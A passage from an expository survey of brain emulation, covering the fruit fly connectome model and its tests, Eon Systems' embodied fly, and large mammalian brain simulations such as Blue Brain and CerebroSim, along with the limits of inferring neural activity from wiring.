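dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/20 ms

dg/dt = −g/5 ms

V₀ is the resting voltage. W is the only number the team adjusted to make the model work. They set it to 0.275 millivolts so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a particular feeding neuron fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. With that value, the equations imply that about 160 excitatory synapses have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

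The model needed no training and no special hardware. It ran in Brian2, an existing simulator, and took about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate a second of brain activity.

### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the tube, so the team could use MN9's firing in the model to predict whether a real fly would extend its proboscis. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights before activating those neurons, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depended on the measured wiring.

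The team then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies with light, one type at a time, and watched for the same movement. The model had predicted that 11 of the types would cause it, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

Another test led to a discovery about taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had suggested attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, activating these neurons made MN9 fire less, although they could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues tried this in real flies and found the same pattern. This is much stronger evidence than a match to known results, because the modellers could not have tuned the model to fit an experiment that nobody had done.

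The researchers also tested the model on a second behaviour, in which a fly cleans its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that the first group would activate this neuron strongly and the second would not, and recordings from living flies confirmed both predictions. The synapse counts alone would not have suggested this difference, which arises in the model because the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect.

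### What the 91% means

The team could check 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. But 106 of those predictions came from the light-activation test, where most types of neuron have no effect on MN9. Predicting "no movement" for every type would have been right 87% of the time on that test, against 95% for the model. Without that test, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but most of the predictions were yes-or-no answers about two well-studied circuits.

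The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model misses any behaviour that starts when one neuron releases another from inhibition. The team thinks this is why it failed to predict that a neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding. The model was also wrong about a type called Usnea, and a genetic experiment suggested that Usnea depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also omits gap junctions, non-spiking neurons, changing internal states and differences in cell shape, and the team does not trust its absolute firing rates.

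The predicted signs matter too. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false positives in the light-activation test rose from 1% to 16%. Changing W by 30% in either direction had a much smaller effect, and accuracy was still 85% to 88%.

The fly and roundworm results come from tests too different to show how much better the fly's wiring predicts its activity. The fly results look far better, since a model based on the worm's wiring predicted its neurons' responses worse than a constant guess. But Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across thousands of pairs of worm neurons, while most of the fly predictions concerned only whether a neuron would respond or a movement would happen. The fly's brain may also be easier to model, since many of its neurons spike and, as Mineault points out, fly brains have much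 the same wiring from one animal to the next.

### Training the missing values

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties because nobody had measured each one separately. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find the missing values by training a model of the motion-detecting circuits behind the eye. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns. Most of the real neurons it represents send graded signals instead of spikes.

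They took the connections and the number of synapses from measured wiring and assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties. This left 734 unknown numbers:

- how quickly each type of neuron responds,
- each type's resting voltage,
- the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

Without the wiring, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

The team showed the network clips from an animated film and trained it to detect how each part of the picture was moving. A second, smaller network estimated the motion from the neurons' activity. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion on its own. Backpropagation adjusted the unknown numbers until the estimates were good.

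The researchers used no recordings of real neurons to train the models, so they could test them against 26 published studies. Many cells in the fly's visual system respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, or mainly when it gets darker. Taken together, the ten best models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where biologists knew it. The models also reproduced the behaviour of T4 and T5, the neurons where the fly's brain first detects the direction of motion.

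Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers got the preferences for light and dark right, but not the preferred directions. Trained models did poorly if their wiring specified only which types of cell connect, not the connections between individual neurons.

Even together, wiring and training did not always determine how a neuron would behave. The team trained 50 models with identical wiring, which fell into three groups according to the behaviour of a type of neuron called T4c. In the first group T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in a real fly. In the second it responded to downward motion, and in the third it had no preferred direction. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the group with the direction reversed. This difference of less than half a percent is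 a weak basis for choosing between two opposite mechanisms. Recordings of T4c show which group is correct, and selecting the models that match them also corrects the behaviour of two other types of neuron.

Modelling as search succeeded here because a computer can score motion detection without a living fly. It is much harder to define a score for hunger, sleep or courtship, and a fly's brain has to manage all of them with overlapping circuits.

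The model also came out longer after its data than the FlyWire model did. It used older reconstructions of parts of the visual system, published in the second half of the 2010s, and appeared about five years after the last of them. The team had to merge two partial datasets and write an algorithm to assign many of the neurons to columns. Software accounted for some of the delay, though incomplete data caused much of the extra work.

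### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food. The fly stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

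The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and calls the project an integration of published parts. The main ones are the 2024 brain model and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints. They exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Food touching the legs activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
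2. The brain model calculates which neurons fire as a result.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them control turning, one controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn those signals into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, speeds up, grooms or eats, but the controllers coordinate its legs when it walks. Their developers had trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, where further circuits produce the movements. Eon used only a few of these neurons and left out the nerve cord.

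Eon also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The fly has a visual system based on the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon describes the visual system's activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The fly finds its food by invisible taste cues instead.

Developers had trained the movement controllers and the visual model beforehand. The synapses in the 2024 brain model did not change as the fly explored, and Eon says that plasticity, internal states and hormones are largely missing. Eon's fly cannot become full, whereas a real fly responds to sugar differently when it has just eaten than when it is hungry.

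The 91% accuracy figure is for the 2024 brain model, which had no body, so it doesn't measure how well Eon's fly matches a real one. Eon's announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave 95%, also for the earlier model. That matches the light-activation test, in which the model was right about 101 of 106 neuron types. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly.

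### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues showed that a realistic walk can easily mislead people. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a simulation of the roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked realistically, though a worm's wiring contains no instructions for using legs. The trained network had learned to walk using whatever signals the worm's neurons provided.

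Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the virtual body in the same way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

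The objection applies fully to the fly's walking, which the controllers would produce whatever brain was steering them. It is weaker for feeding, because Eon read the output from MN9, a neuron with a known function, and shuffling the weights in the 2024 model almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9. A useful control would be to run the whole embodied fly with a shuffled connectome and see which behaviours remain.

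Connecting existing parts is quick once other people have published the map, the brain model and the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a personal blog post, criticizes Eon for not releasing its code and reports replicating part of the project in about three days from the company's description.

### Doom, Super Mario and Beat Saber

The publication of the male connectome on 3 September 2026 prompted a series of hobby projects. By 6 September the developer Alex Wormuth was training a network based on the map to play the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, and his program translated the resulting activity into game controls, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. A day later Jessica Paquette posted a video of a similar network playing Super Mario 64, with Mario repeatedly bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*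 reported that others used the connectome in Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

These projects are weaker evidence that software can follow data within days than they first appear. Mineault examined the ones whose source he could find and concluded that most did not show a working loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly had said that it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It also made little use of its visual input.

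The reason is easiest to see with a simple interface. Suppose a program reads the activity r₁, r₂, … of many neurons and calculates a command for the game as

command = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

where the developer trains the numbers a₁, a₂, … to get a good score. If the network is large and its activity changes as the song goes on, there will often be some set of numbers that produces the right commands at the right times. This can work with scrambled wiring too, because the training adapts to whatever activity is there. A high score on that one song would then show only that the interface had enough numbers to adjust. A more convincing demonstration would need to play new songs and do clearly better than the same program with a scrambled connectome.

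Other projects trained a more flexible controller on top of the connectome, or used backpropagation to change its connections. Mineault enjoyed these projects but considered the connectome "beside the point" in them. In Wormuth's project, damage in the game stimulated two dopamine cells as reinforcement. In a living fly, dopamine can change synapses, but a wiring diagram doesn't contain the rule for how they change, so a programmer has to supply one.

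An artificial controller can make a virtual fly move realistically without modeling a fly's brain. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically and can use its eyes to steer, controlled by an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. Its builders fairly described it as a realistic model of the fly's body and movement. The other demonstrations would be easier to judge if their developers compared them with a controller like this one.

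### What a fly model still lacks

The 2024 brain model comes close to the 2025 survey's standard for a minimal brain emulation. It covers just over 90% of the neurons in the finished FlyWire map, which meets the lower of the survey's two thresholds but not the higher. It also falls short on the diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. A programmer could give each type its own equation in an afternoon, but someone would still have to measure or estimate the values in those equations.

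A model that met this standard would still have to pass tests against real flies. Shiu and colleagues tested their model well for part of the brain by activating and silencing neurons in both the model and the animal. To test the rest, researchers would need to do something like the worm experiments, stimulating neurons throughout the fly's brain and recording how the others respond. Modellers would also need recordings from hungry, full, sleepy and courting flies to capture the effects of neuromodulation.

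Progress may come soonest on the body. The male map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can begin to replace trained walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. Mineault calls this a potential game changer. The circuits still have to drive muscles, though, and Eon Systems suggests that learning how the firing of particular neurons produces movement may take more imaging or electrical recordings.

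Emulating learning is further off. Flies can learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock, and an emulation should be able to do the same without a programmer training it for the task. To do so, it needs rules for how its synapses change and their starting strengths, which synapse counts only approximate. Januszewski and Jain report that a team has used a connectome and other data to model learning in part of an electric fish's brain, which gives some reason for hope.

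## Simulations at the scale of mammalian brains

The fly model came out together with the map it was based on, but simulations of mammalian brains have mostly come before the maps. Several groups had computers fast enough to run a model of a mouse cortex, or even a simple model of a whole human brain, long before anyone could map either one. They ran their models using statistics and estimates to fill in the missing wiring. Their results show how much computing power can achieve without measurements of that wiring.

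### Blue Brain

In July 2005 Henry Markram's laboratory at EPFL, a Swiss university, launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM. They planned to simulate a cortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide that contains roughly 10,000 neurons in a rat, within two to three years. The model would include ion channels, which puts it at about level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, and would run on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's data came mainly from 15,000 experiments on the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch.

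The team had a first column running by the end of 2007, more or less on schedule, but Markram and his colleagues did not publish a full scientific account until October 2015, in the journal *Cell*. The published model covers about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It has about 37 million synapses and 31,000 neurons, roughly a thousandth of the neurons in the rat's whole cortex.

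Nobody had mapped the synapses in such a piece of tissue, so the team generated them:

1. They traced the shapes of about 1,000 real neurons, sorted them into 55 types and measured how the different types fire.
2. They filled a virtual block of cortex with copies of these neurons, in realistic proportions for each layer.
3. A program found the places where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse.
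4. It then deleted most of these candidates, until averages such as the number of synapses between two connected neurons matched experiments.
5. Each remaining synapse received a strength based on measurements of similar connections. Biologists had measured only a small fraction of the roughly 2,000 kinds of connection in the model, so the team had to extrapolate the rest.

The simulated tissue reproduced the results of several experiments that the team had not tuned it to match. When they lowered the calcium level, for example, the neurons stopped firing in synchronised bursts and began firing irregularly, as real tissue does. This is a success for the method, but many different wirings could produce the same behaviour in large groups of neurons. Also in 2015, a Harvard team led by Jeff Lichtman traced the connections in a tiny piece of mouse cortex and found that closeness alone does not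 predict which axons and dendrites form synapses. Blue Brain's deletion step corrected the averages but left which neurons connected to each other largely to chance. The model also had no plasticity, neuromodulation, gap junctions or non-neural cells.

Markram publicly aimed to simulate far more than a small piece of rat cortex. In 2009 he promised a simulated human brain within a decade, and a year later *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010) introduced him as inching closer to "a truly conscious machine". National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain* describes how he planned to fill in the missing data. He wanted a complete list of which genes are active in which neurons, and was confident that he could use it to deduce the mix of neurons in each part of the brain and the electrical behaviour of each type, or even to grow a neuron's branches from scratch. He believed that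 a unified model lets researchers predict unknowns from existing knowledge.

That is a reasonable argument for building a model early, and the 2015 paper shows that doing so can work for averages. But someone still has to test the model's predictions in real tissue, and a bigger model makes more predictions to test. Blue Brain ended in December 2024 after nineteen years. Its largest detailed simulation had about 4 million neurons from the rat's touch cortex, and the project never produced a tested model of any animal's whole brain.

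### The Human Brain Project

Markram's larger plan became the Human Brain Project. It was a finalist for one of two European Union grants worth 1 billion euros each when Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* reported on it. The project was meant to combine everything neuroscientists had discovered, from ion channels to conscious decisions, in one supercomputer model. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described the goal as "a complete simulation of the human brain" and compared it to a flight simulator.

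The project won its grant and began in October 2013. The billion euros was a target for ten years of funding from all sources. The final total was about 600 million euros, of which the EU paid about 400 million.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission objecting to the plan, and several hundred more signed it later. The project had just cut cognitive neuroscience from its core programme, and the signatories thought what remained was too narrow and badly governed. Some also thought it was much too early to simulate a whole human brain. The signatories asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project if it did not change.

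A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Germany's Jülich Research Centre, reported in March 2015 and agreed with most of the criticism. It found that the project had lost scientific credibility by raising unrealistic expectations, and it recommended changing the governance and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. By then the project's board had voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee that included Markram. The project turned to building shared tools for other researchers, such as brain atlases, databases, simulators and neuromorphic computers. It closed in September 2023, leaving many of these tools on a platform called EBRAINS.

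Its simulations of the whole brain were much simpler than originally planned. As Lu and colleagues explain, it built them around The Virtual Brain, a program that models the average behaviour of populations of neurons instead of individual cells. This is level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. The program can be useful at that level, and doctors have tested it in a large clinical trial. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one human hemisphere that includes individual neurons, but only 3.5 million of them, with 42 billion synapses. The cortex of a real hemisphere has about 8 billion neurons.

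Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat". That is a fair judgment of its original goal, but not of the atlases and tools it produced. The project is also an imperfect test of the strong version of the claim, because it gave up that goal early and management was part of the problem. Still, its critics complained about missing knowledge and bad priorities, which faster computers would not have fixed.

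### Bigger computers, bigger networks

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, by guessing the wiring. Simulating one second took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) notes that the published reports did not describe the details.

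IBM researchers simulated 8 million neurons in 2007, about as many as in a mouse's cortex, and 1.6 billion in 2009. When IBM compared the second network to a cat's cortex, Markram wrote to the company calling the claim a hoax, because the simulated neurons were single points without branches or detailed ion channels. He had a good point, since matching the number of neurons in a cat's cortex doesn't reproduce the cortex. The same objection applies to the larger simulations that followed.

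| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum (2020) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, Japan | 578 | Connection probabilities from anatomy | Firing rates at rest and during an eye reflex |
| Digital Twin Brain (2022–2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors, China | 65–119 | One person's brain scans, plus averages | Match to brain-scan signals |
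| Mouse cortex (2025) | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, Japan | Up to 32 | Atlases of mouse cell types and connections | Speed and scale |
| Human cortex scale (2025) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER, Germany | – | Random | Projection from smaller runs |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, China | – | Brain scans, plus random draws | Spike patterns of 5,638 neurons |

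None of these simulations used a connectome.

The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons and a very regular structure. Yamaura and colleagues therefore only needed to specify the number of cells of each type in one square millimetre and the probability that one cell connects to another at a given distance. They assigned one such square to each of the K computer's 82,944 nodes, for a total of 68 billion neurons, about as many as in a human cerebellum.

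At rest, the model's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fired 55 times a second, within the range of 49 to 67 measured in rodents. But Golgi cells, which inhibit their neighbours, fired only once every ten seconds instead of 2 to 25 times a second. When the team simulated a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, the Purkinje cells' firing rose and fell within the range seen in animals.

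In a living animal this reflex improves with practice, but the model had no plasticity, so it could not learn. Yamaura and colleagues point out that simulating the learning would have been impractical anyway, because it takes hours or days. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, so one hour of practice would have occupied the whole K computer for 24 days. More computing power would clearly help here, but only once somebody has supplied the right learning rules.

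### The Digital Twin Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du et al., 2022) describes a simulation of the whole brain by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai. The group based its large-scale structure on the brain of one of the researchers, which they scanned with magnetic resonance imaging. They divided his brain into voxels, cubes three millimetres across, and gave each voxel a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter. A second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another.

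Neither scan shows individual neurons or synapses, and the second doesn't show which way a connection runs. The team gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 incoming synapses and each neuron in the cerebellum 100, although the real number can reach 10,000. All the neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire models, and signals between them took no time to travel. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30 times a second.

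The team then adjusted the synapses to match a scan of the same person's brain activity. There were too many synapses to fit each one separately, so they assumed that synaptic strengths follow the same distribution for neurons of the same type in the same voxel, and fitted only the distributions. They did this on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used the results to set the strengths in the full network.

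While the person rested, the signals from the fitted model and his brain had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Despite the high correlation, this is weak evidence that the model works like his brain.

### Why a brain scan is a weak test

The scan does not record spikes. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of several seconds. To compare the model with the scan, the team calculated the signal that the model's activity would produce. In simplified form, the signal from a voxel with n neurons is

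signal = h(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

where r₁ is the firing rate of neuron 1, r₂ that of neuron 2 and so on, and h describes how blood flow responds over time. The signal depends on the total, so it stays the same if half the neurons double their firing and the other half fall silent. It would also stay the same if someone rewired all the neurons within the voxel, provided that their total activity didn't change.

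This sum discards a great deal of information. A voxel of cortex in the model has about 830,000 neurons. If each fires 7 times a second, they produce nearly 5 million spikes in the 0.8 seconds between scans, and the scanner reduces all of them to one number. A ten-minute scan of the model's roughly 24,000 voxels would give about 18 million numbers. Lu and colleagues put the number of parameters in the full model at 49.5 trillion, or almost 3 million for each number in the scan.

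They report that networks of any larger size can produce scan signals highly consistent with those of the 200-million-neuron version. This saves a lot of computing, but it also means that a good match to scan signals is not evidence that the model has the right number of neurons, let alone the right connections. A later study with the same platform, *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024), used only 9.45 million neurons and again fitted them to scan signals.

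The 0.93 also measures the model's fit to data that the team was using to adjust it. In a harder test, the same person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The model didn't simulate eyes, so the team inferred the input to its visual cortex from the scan of his, then let the activity spread. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual cortex, which the team had fitted, and averaged 0.53 across the brain. It was 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem.

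The 0.53 correlation is more informative than the 0.93 because the team did not refit the rest of the brain to the task. The match was also better in regions with more connections to the visual input, which suggests that the large-scale wiring contributed to it. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in a signal. The researchers also used the model's activity to predict the person's ratings, with a correlation of 0.575, though some of that success may have come from the real brain activity they fed into the model. They acknowledge that matching the scans is a limited way to validate the model.

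A stronger test would use recordings of many individual neurons, or perturbation experiments. Researchers can do both in mice, but only for a small part of the brain at a time.

### A mouse cortex in more detail

The Fugaku simulation has far fewer neurons than the human-sized ones but models each in much more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. According to the page for Neulite, the simulator the team used, the cells are "perisomatic" models. In such models, the channels that produce spikes are near the cell body, and the dendrites conduct current passively. The simulated neurons therefore have realistic shapes but leave out much of the computation that real dendrites may do.

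IBM's 2007 simulation had nearly as many neurons as the 2025 simulation and about twice as many synapses, but its neurons were simple and connected at random. Faster computers made the extra detail in the 2025 simulation possible. The measurements used to build it came from the Allen Institute, which had spent years recording cells and tracing the paths between regions of the mouse brain. Those tracings show how strongly one region projects to another, but not which individual neurons connect, so the modellers still had to decide that themselves.

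Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* calls the result a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex", and so does a press release from its Japanese partner, the University of Electro-Communications (2025). The phrase greatly overstates what the team achieved. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be incomplete or wrong. The simulation has no plasticity or neuromodulation and only crude sensory input, and he said fixing these would take much more data than anyone has. He also thinks Fugaku could hold a similar model of a macaque monkey's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons. If so, hardware is already well ahead of the data for monkeys as well as mice.

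### JUPITER and LineShine

The Jülich Research Centre hopes to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on its JUPITER supercomputer. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) presents software that builds a network directly in the memory of graphics processors. In a model of 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex, with 4 million neurons, the software reduced setup time from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation still ran about 15 times slower than real time.

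The researchers measured larger networks on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, with up to 1,024 processors and about 230 million randomly connected neurons. To estimate how much memory still larger networks would need, they had each of four processors build its share of a network, without building the rest or running the simulation. They concluded that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Tangermann writes that the team had already demonstrated this on JUPITER, but in the paper it is a projection.

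In September 2026 a Chinese team, Feng, Lyu and colleagues, reported a simulation with even more neurons in *CerebroSim*. It had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Like the Fudan group, the team used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each voxel and the connections between voxels. They drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random.

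Like Izhikevich's program, CerebroSim can regenerate this wiring instead of storing it. When a neuron fires, the program recreates its connections with a random-number generator, which starts from the same number each time so that the connections are always the same. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. Regenerating connections this way wouldn't work for measured wiring.

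Feng and colleagues provide little biological evidence for such a large simulation. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal version of the model and in one with epilepsy, and describe the normal one as more stable. They do not compare these spikes with recordings from people. They say they left out plasticity because there is not enough biological evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain. The largest simulation therefore still lacks learning, more than twenty years after Blue Brain began.

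Simulator code has kept up well with the hardware. In 2005, Izhikevich needed 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity. The Fudan group needed 65 seconds, though its model had about a twentieth as many synapses. Programmers still have work to do. CerebroSim used only about 1% of its processors' theoretical speed and the mouse cortex simulation less than 2%, but this is an engineering problem on which these teams have been making steady progress.

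### Whether size matters

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, thinks very large simulations are worth running even with imperfect wiring. Tangermann quotes him as saying that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones".

Shrinking a simulated network can distort its behaviour because the neurons share more of their inputs. If each neuron in a network of N neurons receives K inputs chosen at random, any two neurons share a fraction K/N of their inputs on average. With 5,000 inputs each, that is 10% in a network of 50,000 neurons but only 0.000025% in a network of 20 billion. Neurons with many inputs in common tend to fire together, so a small network can be more synchronised than a large one. The modeller can reduce K to compensate, but neurons with fewer inputs also behave differently. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours and so share more inputs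 than this random model predicts, but a smaller network can still behave differently from a full-sized one.

Diesmann is therefore probably right that some features of the brain appear only in models of about the right size. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replies that researchers can make simulations as big as a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain". These views are compatible because a model may have to be large to behave like a brain, but size alone is not enough.

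The fruit fly model by Shiu and colleagues is evidence for Nowotny's point. When they shuffled its weights, the model stayed the same size but stopped responding properly to sugar. Without the real wiring for comparison, they could not have learned that the shuffled network was wrong, however powerful their computer.

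## What a wiring diagram leaves unknown

With the measured wiring, the fly model responded correctly to sugar, but the modellers had to assume a lot that the wiring doesn't show. For instance, they assumed that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. According to *Connectomes*, a recent review, the real relationship is probably not linear. The review describes this kind of simulation as a twin of the wiring running in a single assumed state, not of the living brain. More computing power would help with some of the missing information, though usually less than one might expect.

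### Different settings that fit the same recording

Suppose that neuron B receives input from neurons A and C, and that its activity is a weighted sum of theirs:

B = aA + cC

The wiring diagram shows that both connections exist, but not the values of a and c. If the true values are 2 and 3, and A and C always fire together and equally strongly, then B = (a + c)A = 5A, and any two numbers that add up to 5 fit the recording perfectly.

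| a | c | B when A and C are both 1 | B when only A is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | −4 | 5 | 9 |

In the last row, C inhibits B instead of exciting it. A faster computer couldn't show which row is right, but stimulating only A does so immediately.

Two real neurons rarely vary exactly together, so a long recording does contain some information about a and c, but it may have to be very long to estimate them well. If A and C typically differ by 0.01 and B has random noise of 0.1, estimating c to within 10% takes about 1,100 independent measurements. If A and C differ by only 0.001, it takes about 110,000. Stimulating A alone gives a to within 5% in a single measurement. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want more perturbation experiments, and why it was worth stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time.

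The same problem appears in real circuits. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The model had one neuron for each group and seven synapses between them. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, giving more than 20 million combinations. About a fifth produced the right kind of rhythm, and around 450,000 matched the timing in real lobsters. The synapses and ion channels varied widely among these successful models.

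Someone who wants a generic lobster circuit needs to find only any one of the 450,000 solutions, but someone copying a particular lobster needs the one that matches it. Models that behave alike in normal conditions may behave differently in others. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues found a case of this in living crabs in 2012. When they warmed the same circuit, it kept its rhythm up to about 23°C in every crab, then broke down in ways that differed between crabs.

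Theory can rule out some of the wrong settings. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) studied a model of the macaque's visual cortex whose connection data left many values uncertain. They derived equations for the average activity of each population of neurons, and required that the network neither fall silent nor fire heavily all the time. Small changes to the connections were then enough to produce realistic activity in each area and layer. The method required no new experiment, but it constrains populations of neurons and not individual synapses.

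Demanding more behaviour from a model may also narrow the options, but only partly. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on artificial networks, describes thousands of networks trained on tasks such as remembering an input or comparing two pulses. Harder tasks made the networks' internal activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike.

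### How many neurons someone has to record

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) reports a more hopeful result, using two artificial networks with identical connections. The teacher network stands in for a brain. The student network starts with the wrong properties for its neurons and synapses, and training adjusts these until the student reproduces the teacher's activity.

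*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome is often not enough to predict neural activity. A "student" network with the same wiring as a "teacher" network can perform the teacher's task using different internal activity. But if the student also has to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it tends to reproduce the activity of the unrecorded neurons too.

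The number of neurons in that subset depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the size of the network. For example, if 10,000 neurons all follow different mixtures of five patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons can reveal those patterns, and the wiring then limits how the other neurons can take part. The theory also helps researchers choose which neurons to record, so in this case computation saves laboratory work.

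This is probably the best reason to think that emulation won't require a recording of every neuron. But the student had the teacher's equations and lacked only the values in them, whereas someone modelling a brain may lack the values and also have the wrong equations. Another limitation is that a network doing one simple task has few patterns of activity. Nobody knows how many a human brain produces in a year, and a recording made during one task can't reveal patterns that appear only in others.

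### How much happens inside one neuron

Some of the uncertainty is about the equations themselves. A point neuron model adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, but real dendrites do more. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much more in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random input spikes to a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, with all its branches and ion channels, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond.

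The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to the chemical glutamate but pass much more current when the membrane's voltage is already raised. When the team removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

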